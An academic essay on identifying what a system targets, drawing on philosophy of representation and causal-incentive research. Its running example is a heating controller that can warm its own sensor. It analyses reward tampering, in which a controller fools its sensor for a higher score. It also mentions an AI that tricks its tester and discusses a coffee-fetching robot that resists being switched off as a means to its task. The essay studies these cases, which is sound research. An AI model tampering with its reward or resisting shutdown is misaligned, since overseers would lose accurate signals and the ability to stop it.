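The example also shows how much depends on the first condition. Suppose a room gets cold only when the weather does. A thermostat then responds to cold weather by responding to the cold room, so the asymmetry alone would favour the weather over the room, just as it favours the room over the reading. To favour the room over the weather, one has to add that makers and buyers chose thermostats to respond to cold rooms. That is plausible, but it relies on knowledge of what people wanted from thermostats, which the causal chain does not provide.

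### What the state is good for

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain what a state represents by what happens after it occurs. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. The eagle call means "eagle" because looking up is the right response to an eagle. It would still mean this if clouds and low-flying aircraft set off most of the calls, since a monkey gains nothing by looking up at a cloud.

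In the general scheme, a state $R$ leads to behaviour $B$, and the system that uses $R$ has the function of achieving some end $E$. The state represents $C$, the condition that ensures that $B$ achieves $E$. For a frog that snaps at passing insects, $C$ is the presence of an insect and not a pattern on the retina, because the frog gets its nourishment from the insect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this excludes the nearer causes. A frog must detect food to use it, and it detects food only if light forms a suitable image on its retina, so the image may also be a condition for success.

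An account can also place the frog's goal too far along the causal chain. Catching an insect helps a frog only if the insect reaches its stomach and the nutrients reach its blood, and selection favors these steps only because they lead to reproduction. For this reason, Papineau once accepted that what the frog's state represents is indeterminate. He now answers that each part of an organism has a *specific function*, the most immediate effect for which that part is responsible. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, so if the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, the system that controls the frog's tongue has done its job once it has caught the insect, even if the frog cannot swallow.

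Papineau applies this to desires. The specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has done that even if a faulty stomach makes the water useless. On this view, a system targets the specific effect that its motivating state has the function of producing.

In a heating system's feedback loop, the temperature reading is causally closer to the controller than the room is on the input side, but further away on the output side, because the burner has to warm the room before the reading can rise. On a theory based on the most immediate effect of the system's work, the warm room therefore comes before the higher reading.

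Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to show what can go wrong when content depends on benefits. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets them detect red and makes them enjoy it. They then climb hills each morning to see the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation benefits them only by helping them avoid snorf, so on Millikan's theory the kimu's state represents an absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk towards it. On Neander's theory the state also represents red, because red things cause it and an absence of snorf does not.

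Papineau replies that our intuitions add to the story by imagining a visual system that could also help the kimu find apples or avoid blood, in which case the common factor in all its uses would be red. If the state only ever keeps the kimu away from snorf, "no snorf here" is a reasonable reading of it. His reply is fair as a point about content, but it does not help predict where the kimu will walk, because the flag shows that they follow red whatever their state represents.

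### Many signals for one thing

Schulte's own solution is that only states produced by a *constancy mechanism* represent distant things. Such a mechanism tracks a stable feature while the sensory input varies. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina grows, and white paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room. The toad's cells likewise respond to worms across very different retinal patterns. Schulte argues that since no single pattern usually causes the cells' state, that state must represent the worm.

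A heating controller can have a simple constancy mechanism. Suppose its sensor hangs above a radiator and reads 3 degrees too high whenever the radiator is on, and the controller subtracts 3 degrees at those times. It then estimates 20 degrees from a reading of 23 when the radiator is on and from a reading of 20 when it is off. The room is at 20 degrees in both cases, although the readings differ. If a lamp warms the sensor by another 2 degrees, the controller's estimate of the room's temperature will be 2 degrees too high.

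Schulte requires a state to represent the most natural of the candidate causes, by which he means the least disjunctive one, the one that takes the fewest "or"s to describe. This rules out the claim that the estimate represents "a reading of 23 with the radiator on, or a reading of 20 with it off". If several equally natural causes remain, he chooses the nearest, which makes the potassium-seeking toad's state about a red speck.

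Garson thinks Dretske's earlier argument is better than Schulte's. Constancy is one way for many different inputs to produce the same internal state. Dretske's argument covers every such way, including cases where the sight, sound or touch of a rattlesnake can produce the same state. Schulte gives no separate reason for restricting the argument to constancy. Garson also finds the naturalness rule ad hoc, since its only purpose is to remove an unwanted answer. He denies that the choice between redness and potassium is a distality problem, because both are properties of the same insect.

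Dretske appeals to learning to avoid the long "or" of signals. A kangaroo rat that already recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may learn to recognise their smell, and later some other sign. No fixed list of signals gives the content of its state, because the list can always grow. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list stops growing when the rat dies, so it is then complete. Garson replies that the list was never the content, even for one rat at one time, because the mechanism that rats share has the function of responding to whatever signals learning adds, and that function doesn't specify a particular list.

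This answers Loewer, but "whatever signals learning adds" is still a description of signals. The snake seems the better candidate for what is represented because it explains why these signals belong together. A rattle, a smell and a shape on the ground have little else in common. The radiator example offers weaker support, because "the reading, less 3 when the radiator is on" is a short description of a signal and hardly more disjunctive than "the temperature of the room". A controller that could learn to use draughts, fuel bills and complaints would better support the view that the goal state represents the room, for much the same reason that Bennett's unity condition did.

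### Goals without a history

Some philosophers would rather not make goals depend on the distant past. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground functions in how an organism maintains itself now. Organisms, unlike rocks, tables and cars, use energy to build and repair the parts that keep them alive. The heart has the function of pumping because the liver, lungs and veins depend on its pumping, and the heart depends on them in turn.

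Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea to behaviour. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a web of habits that depend on each other can flourish or break down as a whole. Goals are temporary stable states that organise this web. To be goal-directed, behaviour must start in relation to a goal, adjust when something disturbs it, and end appropriately, with the organism either reaching the goal or giving up in a coherent way. Errors are failures of coordination within the web.

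This gives a clear answer for the toad's body, since a toad that catches only worm-shaped dummies will starve, however many of the right patterns reach its retina. The answer is less clear for behaviour, because a large network of habits might also organise itself around a signal and last a long time. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini (2024) contrast selection history with another alternative, which defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. Earlier accounts of this kind had trouble explaining malfunction, according to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, and newer ones look at what a type of trait regularly contributes. But we can't use an account that starts from goals to determine which goals a machine has.

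The theories disagree about a wall thermostat with one sensor, even if we count its makers' choices as a kind of selection:

| Account | What its "too cold" signal represents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Undecided | There is only one route from the room to the signal |
| Neander | A cold room | Responding to the reading is a means of responding to the room |
| Millikan and Papineau | A cold room | Switching on the heat serves its purpose only if the room is cold |
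| Schulte | Not the room | It has no constancy mechanism |
| Barandiaran and Rama | Nothing by its own standards | It does not maintain itself |

Two of the accounts answer "a cold room", but they rely on a history of people choosing thermostats that warm rooms. The earlier case of the AI that tricks its tester shows that such choices may have little to do with a system's own target. A more general worry about relying on history is that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact replica of a human being, this "swampman" would have no history of selection. The historical theories therefore imply that it would represent nothing, although it would find its way around as well as anyone.

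Papineau answers that no swampman exists. Every actual system that represents things has a history of selection, he argues, just as all actual water is H₂O, and nobody can work out how such a system functions without asking what its parts are for. One could likewise define watches without mentioning watchmakers, but nothing would be gained. This is a good reason to study a system's history, but the history isn't a guide to every future action, because a thermostat and its swamp-made twin would both let the room cool if someone held a lamp to the sensor.

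### What training selects for

Papineau allows that learning, like genetic selection, can give a state a function by preserving it for its effects. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this to artificial systems. Training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others. A feature that training preserves has the function of producing the effect it was preserved for.

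Butlin does not think that functions are enough for goals. His example of a system without goals is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training it gives an answer, receives the correct label, and adjusts its weights, and nothing it does affects which image comes next. DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, is different. It learns by reinforcement: it receives a numerical reward after each action, and its action affects what it faces next. DQN estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

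$$\delta = R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new state. If an action brings no immediate reward but leads to a state where high rewards are available, $\delta$ is positive and the estimate rises. In this way, actions get credit for the later rewards they make possible. Butlin counts DQN as an agent with goals because training shaped its actions according to how they contributed to greater reward over whole episodes.

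These goals persist after engineers stop the training and freeze the weights, because the same history still explains the actions. A second network that learned to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples would have no goals, even if it played identically. Butlin also holds that language models trained only to predict the next word have no goals, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. This conclusion does not extend to models that have also been trained with reinforcement learning. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can even act for what we may reasonably call reasons.

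This leaves open whether the trained system targets the reward or the outcome that produced it. Suppose engineers train a network to heat a house, where it cannot reach the sensor, and reward it when the reading is 20. Its actions warm the room, which raises the reading, which produces the reward, which changes the weights. The condensation on the window also clears, but this is a side effect, like the thumping of the heart, because it contributes nothing to the weight changes. The warm room, the reading and the reward all contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a biological parallel from Neander, in which a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it reaches higher ground, finds richer pasture and has better chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. A history of selection can therefore rule out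 side effects, but every step in the chain of means and ends remains a candidate for the target.

The two ways of choosing one link from such a chain give opposite answers here. Neander devised her asymmetry for perception, where it selects something in the world over the signal, but it selects the signal when applied to the effects of training. Training favoured warming the room as a means of getting reward. If the reading had risen in a cold room, the weights would have changed in the same way, and if the room had warmed without affecting the reading, the network would have received no reward. Papineau's rule of the most immediate effect selects the warm room, because the later effects also depend on the sensor and on the program that calculates the reward, and the network is not responsible for either.

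Comparing training with evolution gives some support to the second answer. Reward has roughly the same role in training as reproductive success has in evolution, since both determine what persists. Evolution favoured thirst because animals that drank left more offspring, yet a thirsty animal wants water and may have no idea of offspring. Likewise, a network shaped by reward need not pursue reward. Butlin ties goals to greater reward, but he adds that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His account gives a standard for judging whether a system's actions succeed, and that standard is distinct from the variable that guides them.

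Networks like DQN are a harder case because they contain states that predict reward. Each update adjusts the $Q$ estimates using the reward received. If a faulty sensor gave reward in a cold room during training, the estimates would come to match the reward, not the warmth. It is therefore natural to say that the states that select actions in these networks represent reward. A network that maps observations directly to actions need not contain any such states.

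Even a complete training history may not be enough to determine whether a controller targets the room or the sensor's reading. If the controller cannot reach the sensor, training would favour either kind for the same effects, so both would have the same function despite their different targets. Telling them apart would require testing them in new conditions or looking inside them, for instance by probing for a representation of the goal.

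### Reward as evidence

A signal can train a system without being the system's target. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that reward works this way in people. If reward signals were our target, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them, and love and science would only be ways of pressing it. If reward were the achievement of our sophisticated goals, we would have to explain how we learned those goals, and that learning would also need a target. He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and increase. Similarly, signals from the retina change our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the signals.

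In the formal version, an unknown parameter $\theta$ determines how much basic value each event has. The agent never observes $\theta$, but updates its beliefs about it from observations whose probabilities depend on it. Such an agent has no reason to tamper with its reward, because it knows that a signal it produced itself carries no information about value. Likewise, in the heating example, a controller that knows the equations and knows that it has just warmed its own sensor will not treat a reading of 20 as evidence of a warm room. Its estimate stays at 10, so it loses 0.1 by warming the sensor and gains nothing.

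De Font-Reaulx adds that an agent doesn't need explicit beliefs about $\theta$. Under some technical assumptions, the ordinary learning rule, which corrects by $\delta$, still arrives at basic value if the reward signal is right on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. But then the distality problem returns, because the same learning rule is compatible with describing the learner as seeking health and being misled or as seeking sugar and doing it well.

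His definition of basic value does not settle which of these descriptions is right. He defines it as whatever quantity regulates motivation, and that quantity need not correspond to anything in the world. Someone could organise their life around holiness, for example, even if holiness did not exist. A better test is whether the system can correct for a signal it has reason to distrust. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less without having tasted anything new. A heating network that only averages its past rewards cannot make that kind of correction, so we have little reason to say that it seeks warm rooms and has been misled by its sensor.

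## Ends, means and side effects in causal models

Theories of representation locate a system's goal in its history or its inner states. Researchers who use causal models instead write the goal as a utility function, then work out which other variables a system with that goal would benefit from changing.

### Incentives to control a variable

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gave an early definition, under which an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could get more utility by setting that variable however it liked. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this includes things the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would always have such an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Both heating controllers would have one on the weather, because a warm day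 would save them the cost of heating.

Carey and colleagues therefore consider only the effects of the agent's own decision, and ask whether the agent's utility depends on the decision's effect on a particular variable. They called this dependence a control incentive, and *Agent Incentives*, a later paper by much the same group, calls it an *instrumental control incentive*. The blog post *incentives from a causal perspective* explains it by splitting the decision into two copies, one that influences only the variable and another that influences everything else. If the first copy affects the utility, the variable carries the incentive.

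For example, when the reading controller cannot reach its sensor, it heats the room and scores 0.7. Suppose it still heats, and still loses 0.3 points for doing so, but the room has the temperature it would have had if the controller had done nothing. The room and the reading are then both at 10, and the score falls to −0.3. The controller therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the room's temperature.

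Formally, a policy $\pi$ is a rule that selects an action for each set of observations $o$ the agent might make. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there are observations $o$ with a probability above zero and an alternative action $a$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_a} \mid o\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid o\right]$$

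Here $X_a$ is the value that $X$ would have had under action $a$. $U_{X_a}$ is the utility when $X$ takes that value and the agent's actual action determines everything else. In the basic example, the heating controllers observe nothing before acting, so $o$ can be omitted.

Carey and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so no choice of numbers can produce an incentive. When there is a path, they produce an incentive by letting each variable on the path copy the one before it and setting all the others to 0. The agent then gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, but the utility falls to 0 if $X$ takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0.

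The main example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to influence both. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer's decision has no effect on illness. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are unrelated to the decision and the test. The causal diagram alone rules out an incentive to influence illness or the reviews.

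However, a diagram cannot show that an incentive is present, because that depends on the numbers in the model. When the reading controller can reach its sensor, the diagram still has a path from the controller's action through the room and the reading to its score, but the controller now warms the sensor and scores 0.9. If the room had the temperature that heating would have given it, the reading would still be 20 and the score 0.9, so the controller no longer has an incentive on the room.

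Raising the penalty for warming the sensor from 0.1 to 0.4 restores the incentive on the room's temperature, because the controller then prefers to heat the room, although the arrows in the diagram are unchanged. At a penalty of exactly 0.3, heating the room and warming the sensor both score 0.7, so both are optimal. The room's temperature makes a difference only when the controller heats the room. Since the definition requires a difference under every optimal policy, there is no incentive on the room.

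The room controller never has an incentive on the reading, whatever the penalties, because no arrow leads from the reading to its score.

The table compares the controllers at the original penalties. The last two columns each show the score when one variable is replaced with its value under whichever other action changes the score most. If that score differs from the actual score, there is an incentive on that variable.

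| Controller | Sensor | Best action | Actual score | Score with a different room temperature | Score with a different reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | In or out of reach | Heat the room | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reading | Out of reach | Heat the room | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Reading | Within reach | Warm the sensor | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

When the sensor is out of reach, both controllers have an incentive of the same size on the room's temperature. An incentive on a variable therefore doesn't show whether a system targets that variable directly or indirectly. The controllers differ in that only the reading controller has an incentive on the reading.

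Bentham's test for ends and means can be turned into an intervention. Suppose someone tapes an ice pack to the sensor, so that it reads 10 whatever the room's temperature. The room controller still scores 0.7 for heating the room, but the reading controller scores −0.3, because it gets no points for a warm room without a higher reading. In the diagram, an end has an arrow directly into the utility, while a means affects the utility only through other variables. A variable can be both, as the room's temperature would be for a controller that got half a point for a warm room and half a point for a high reading.

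Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable acts as a proxy for another, because an incentive on either may lead to the same decisions. For example, when the sensor is out of reach, the room controller raises the reading exactly as often as a controller that has an incentive on the reading, even though the room controller has none.

### Acting in order to cause an outcome

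Incentives concern variables, but people often want to know whether an agent acted in order to cause a particular outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

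Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the reasons for a choice, and distinguish it from plans for the future and from intentional mental states. Their definition can therefore apply to a heating controller without implying that the controller has thoughts.

In their arson example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

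Ward and colleagues take a narrower and a wider legal definition of intent from Hal Ashton's work on definitions suitable for algorithms. *Direct intent* requires that the person wants the outcome, if only as a means. *Indirect intent*, or *oblique intent*, also includes side effects that are almost certain to follow from what the person directly intends. In Ashton's example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance. The bomber directly intends to destroy the plane, because the insurance pays out only if that happens. The passengers' deaths bring in no money, but they are almost certain, so the bomber obliquely intends murder.

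Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. Oblique intent also includes side effects that an agent knows it will cause. By that wider definition, Bob also intended to destroy the car, and the room controller intends to raise its reading, since an accurate sensor is certain to register the warmth. The controller would even intend to clear the condensation from the window. There are good reasons to hold people responsible for harm they knew they would cause, but oblique intent is little help in identifying what a system is trying to achieve.

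Direct intent does not require near-certainty. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The robot operates, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would still be worse than operating if the patient were guaranteed to die either way. If the patient had survived, the robot would have intended the survival, however unlikely it was. In both cases the robot operates to influence whether the patient lives, so the definition must distinguish between outcomes of a single variable.

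The definition also covers means. In another of their examples, a robot must fetch coffee, which requires getting beans, operating an espresso machine and resisting attempts to switch it off before it finishes. If the beans were guaranteed to be there, the robot could skip getting them and do the rest. The same is true of the other steps, so the robot intends all of them. Its designers may have wanted only coffee, but the robot still intentionally resists being switched off, as a means of fetching the coffee.

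Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome of a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. But once the model's parameters are specified, one can be present without the other.

Suppose the heating penalty were 1.2 and the sensor were out of reach. Either controller would then leave the room cold, because heating would score −0.2 and not heating would score 0. The score would rise to 1 if the room had the temperature that heating would have produced, without the penalty. The controller therefore has an incentive on the room's temperature that it does not act on. It does not intend the room to be cold, because heating would still be no better than not heating if the room were certain to stay cold.

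Keeping the original penalty, we can add fuel consumption to the diagram as a variable between the action and the penalty. The room controller's score would rise from 0.7 to 1 if it heated the room without using fuel, so fuel consumption carries an incentive. But the controller doesn't intend to burn fuel, because if doing nothing also burned the fuel, doing nothing would score −0.3, much worse than heating. Burning fuel is a side effect that the controller would avoid if it could. The incentive shows that the amount of fuel affects the score, but not whether using more or less would improve it, because the definition only requires the scores to differ.

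### Several reasons, and chance

The simple definition fails when an agent needs several reasons to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to have her friends think well of her, and to get a tax deduction. None of these reasons would be enough alone. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about.

Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 5 to Alice and the donation costs her 6. Donating is then worth 9. If she were guaranteed one of the benefits without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 5, so she would still donate. The simple definition therefore implies that she intended none of the benefits. But if she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would be worth 10, so she would keep it.

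Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good, provided no smaller part of the set would be enough. Any two of Alice's three benefits form such a set, so she intended all of them. The mailing list doesn't belong to any such set, because removing it never changes whether the remaining outcomes are enough.

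The same refinement helps with the coffee robot if its only alternative is to do nothing. Guaranteeing the beans alone would not make doing nothing as good as acting, since the machine would still be off. But guaranteeing all the steps together would make it as good, if those steps were enough to produce the coffee.

The account needs another refinement to handle chance, because an agent may cause an outcome on some occasions and merely benefit from it on others. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends an enemy's submarines signals that lead them towards a minefield. The minefield may be to the east or the west, so the spy intends the submarines to go east in some cases and west in others. Sometimes the signal does not arrive, and the submarines go east or west at random. If they go towards the minefield, the spy gets the desired outcome but did not intentionally cause it, because it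 would have happened whatever the spy did.

The final definition therefore specifies the *settings* in which the agent intends an outcome. A setting fixes every chance factor in the model. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if the outcome's variable belongs to a set $Y$, the setting is among the settings $W$ selected for that variable, and for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$

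$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\right]$$

The left side is the agent's expected utility from what it does. The right side is its expected utility from the alternative when, in the settings $W$, the variables in $Y$ keep the values they would have under $\pi$. $Y$ and $W$ must be minimal, meaning that removing any variable or setting would make the alternative worse than $\pi$.

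This definition builds on 2018 work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who defined an *intention to influence* a variable in much the same way. An agent has this intention if it would be content with some other policy were its effect on the variable going to happen anyway. Ward and colleagues keep this idea but object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an *intention to bring about* a particular outcome. In Ward and colleagues' restatement of that definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the variable, the outcome can occur under its policy, and no other outcome that can occur would be better for it.

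A change to the heating example illustrates the problem. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and on those days the sun warms the room to 22 degrees whether or not the heating is on. The controller gets 2 points when the room is at 22 and 1 point when it is at 20. It cannot predict the sun, so it turns on the heating every day, which brings the room to 20 on cloudy days. After the 0.3 penalty for heating, it averages 1.2 points a day, compared with 1.0 for doing nothing.

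The best outcome that can occur is 22 degrees. Under the 2018 definition, the controller intends to bring about 22 degrees, even though it can't affect that outcome, and doesn't intend to bring about 20 degrees, even though that is its only reason for heating. Ward and colleagues make the same objection, using the example of a video recommender that does best when its user falls asleep with the app running.

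Their own definition gives a more sensible answer. If the room were certain to reach 20 degrees on cloudy days anyway, doing nothing would average 1.5 points, better than heating. The controller therefore intends 20 degrees on cloudy days. A guarantee of 22 degrees on sunny days would add nothing, so the minimality requirement excludes it.

The definition matches the table for the original controllers. When the sensor is out of reach, the reading controller intends both the warm room and the high reading, because guaranteeing either would raise the score for doing nothing from 0 to 1. When the sensor is within reach, it intends only the high reading. In both houses, the room controller intends only the warm room, because a guaranteed reading of 20 in a cold room would leave its score for doing nothing at 0.

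### Utilities, beliefs and later decisions

The theories of feedback and representation were meant to identify a system's goals. These definitions take the goals as given, because whoever writes down the model decides which variables have arrows into the utility. Inferring an unknown utility from behaviour is a separate problem.

The causal account is still useful because, once we know the utility function and how the house works, we can work out whether the room, the reading, the fuel and the condensation are ends, means or side effects. We can also predict how these roles will change if the sensor comes within the system's reach.

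Such predictions assume that the system is good at getting utility. Carey and colleagues regard this as a strength because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing how the system works inside. The assumption also limits which systems the account covers. A simple feedback loop does not compare costs, so it would not switch to a second heater attached to the sensor just because that heater was cheaper. A utility function defined on the reading may describe the loop well in one house and badly in another.

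Whether a system intends an outcome also depends on its beliefs. In an example Ward and colleagues take from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Ward and colleagues therefore apply their definition to the agent's own model of the world.

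The same reasoning applies when the room controller has a false model in which warming the sensor also warms the room. If the room were certain to be warm, doing nothing would score 1 in that model and warming the sensor would score 0.9. The controller therefore intends a warm room, although the room actually stays at 10 degrees.

A model might also have fewer variables than the house, as Marken's equations for control loops do. If a controller's model had a single variable called "temperature" in place of the room's temperature and the sensor's reading, the controller could intend that the temperature be 20, but nothing in the model would determine which of the two it intended. The difference would matter once someone gave the controller a way to warm the sensor. What it did then would depend on how its model changed to include the new action, and its earlier intention would not determine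 that change.

Both the graphical criterion and Ward and colleagues' definition deal with a single decision, so they leave out one reason for the room controller to keep its sensor accurate. Suppose that without heating, the room is at 20 on half of all days and at 10 on the others, and that the controller sees the reading before it acts. With an accurate sensor, it heats only on cold days and averages 0.85 points. With a broken sensor that gives it no information, its best policy is to heat every day, which scores 0.7. It would therefore give up as much as 0.15 points a day to keep the sensor accurate.

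The controller decides whether to heat after the reading has occurred, so that decision cannot give it an incentive to control the reading. The incentive comes from an earlier decision about maintenance, which affects the room through the reading and then the heating decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* separates incentives for control from incentives for information. With an incentive for information, the path from the variable to the utility passes through the agent's decision. In the paper's activity tracker example, the incentive on physical activity is for control, while the incentives on the step count and the tracker's firmware are for information.

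The maintenance and the heating become one decision if the controller chooses a policy for both at the start. Ward and colleagues note that the single-decision setting can represent this choice of policy. The diagram then has a path from the choice of policy through the reading and the later heating to the warm room, so the room controller can also have an incentive on the reading. The simple contrast, in which only one controller has an incentive on the reading, therefore disappears.

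The two controllers still have different incentives regarding the sensor. With an accurate sensor that it cannot warm, the reading controller also averages 0.85 points, but it would score 1 every day if the sensor were stuck at 20. It would therefore give up as much as 0.15 points a day to make the sensor stick at 20, the same amount the room controller would give up to keep it working.

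## Identifying a system's target from its behaviour

The causal definitions of ends and means start from an explicit utility function. A thermostat has none, and an engineer who trains a neural network chooses the reward but not what the network comes to pursue. For these systems, an observer has to infer the target from what the system does, or from what it would do under other conditions.

### Changing what the actions do

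*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Producing a good result is not enough. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The same idea gives a test for targets. A system is trying to influence a variable if it would change its policy when its actions affected that variable differently.

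The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on the middle square of an icy row of three. It steps left or right, and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so the mouse steps right. If the ice became so slippery that a step to the right usually took the mouse left, a mouse that knew this would step left. On the original ice, it would also step left if it knew that the cheese was usually on the left.

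The mouse therefore adapts to changes in how its steps affect its position and in how its position affects its chance of getting cheese. To find out whether it wants the position or the cheese for its own sake, the experimenter breaks the link between them. If the mouse were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stood, it would no longer care how slippery the ice was, so its position is only a means to getting the cheese.

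The general procedure assumes that the experimenter can change the rule by which each variable depends on its causes. Kenton and colleagues call this rule the variable's *mechanism*. An agent's policy is the mechanism of its decision.

1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and record which mechanisms respond.
2. If the mechanism of $V$ responds to the mechanism of $W$, fix everything that $W$ directly affects, so that $W$ no longer makes a difference to anything else. If $V$ still responds, $W$ matters for its own sake.
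3. Now fix everything that $V$ directly affects. If $V$ stops responding, it was adapting for the sake of its effects.
4. If $W$ and $V$ pass both checks, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility.

The system must be able to learn about each change before it settles on a policy. Powers's test for the controlled variable, by contrast, disturbs a system whose policy stays the same.

The procedure can distinguish the two heating controllers even in a house where neither can reach its sensor. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the sensor, so that it always reads 10, and tries a working heater and a broken one. The room controller heats if the heater works and does nothing if it is broken. The reading controller does nothing in either case, because heat can no longer raise its reading. If the experimenter keeps the heater working and varies whether the sensor is connected, the room controller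 always heats, but the reading controller heats only when the sensor is connected.

This test assumes that both controllers detect every change, a strong assumption when the target is a hidden state. Once the sensor is disconnected, a controller with no other source of information cannot discover by trial and error whether the heater works. A room controller would behave the same with a working or broken heater, so the test would not show that it targets the room's temperature. An experimenter can tell a person that the heater is broken, but a wall thermostat has no input for that information.

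The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings its goal. Without correctness in the model, it labels the thermometer itself the goal. Similarly, an experimenter who left the sensor out of a model of the heating system would see the reading controller respond to changes in the heater. Finding no variable in the model beyond the room, the experimenter would conclude that the controller was targeting the room.

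### The thermostat and its makers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep turning the heater on whenever the room is cold, so by this test it is not an agent, and it targets neither the room's temperature nor the reading. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

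They do not say whether this larger system targets the room or the reading, but their procedure can be used to find out. If the makers learned that every sensor would be stuck at 10, they would presumably still care whether the heater warmed or cooled the room, and might sell a timer instead. The larger system therefore targets the room. However, this is mostly a fact about the makers. If a sensor develops a fault after the thermostat leaves the factory, the thermostat will let the room cool, whatever its makers wanted.

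For a trained network, the training process takes the place of the makers. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning would adopt a different policy only if someone retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent and generally not the finished network. If the reward depends on the sensor's reading, the network and its training together target the reading, but the finished network would not necessarily warm its sensor if it could.

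The parts of a system can also have different targets from the whole. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these predictions to choose actions. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic's goal is to predict accurately, while the actor's is to get a high rating from the critic. A model that treats only the critic as an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward, which they consider plainly wrong. When they model the actor and critic as a single agent, the system has an incentive to influence both the world and its reward.

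### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the same causal model can be drawn with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. They start instead from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), quantifies how much doing so helps.

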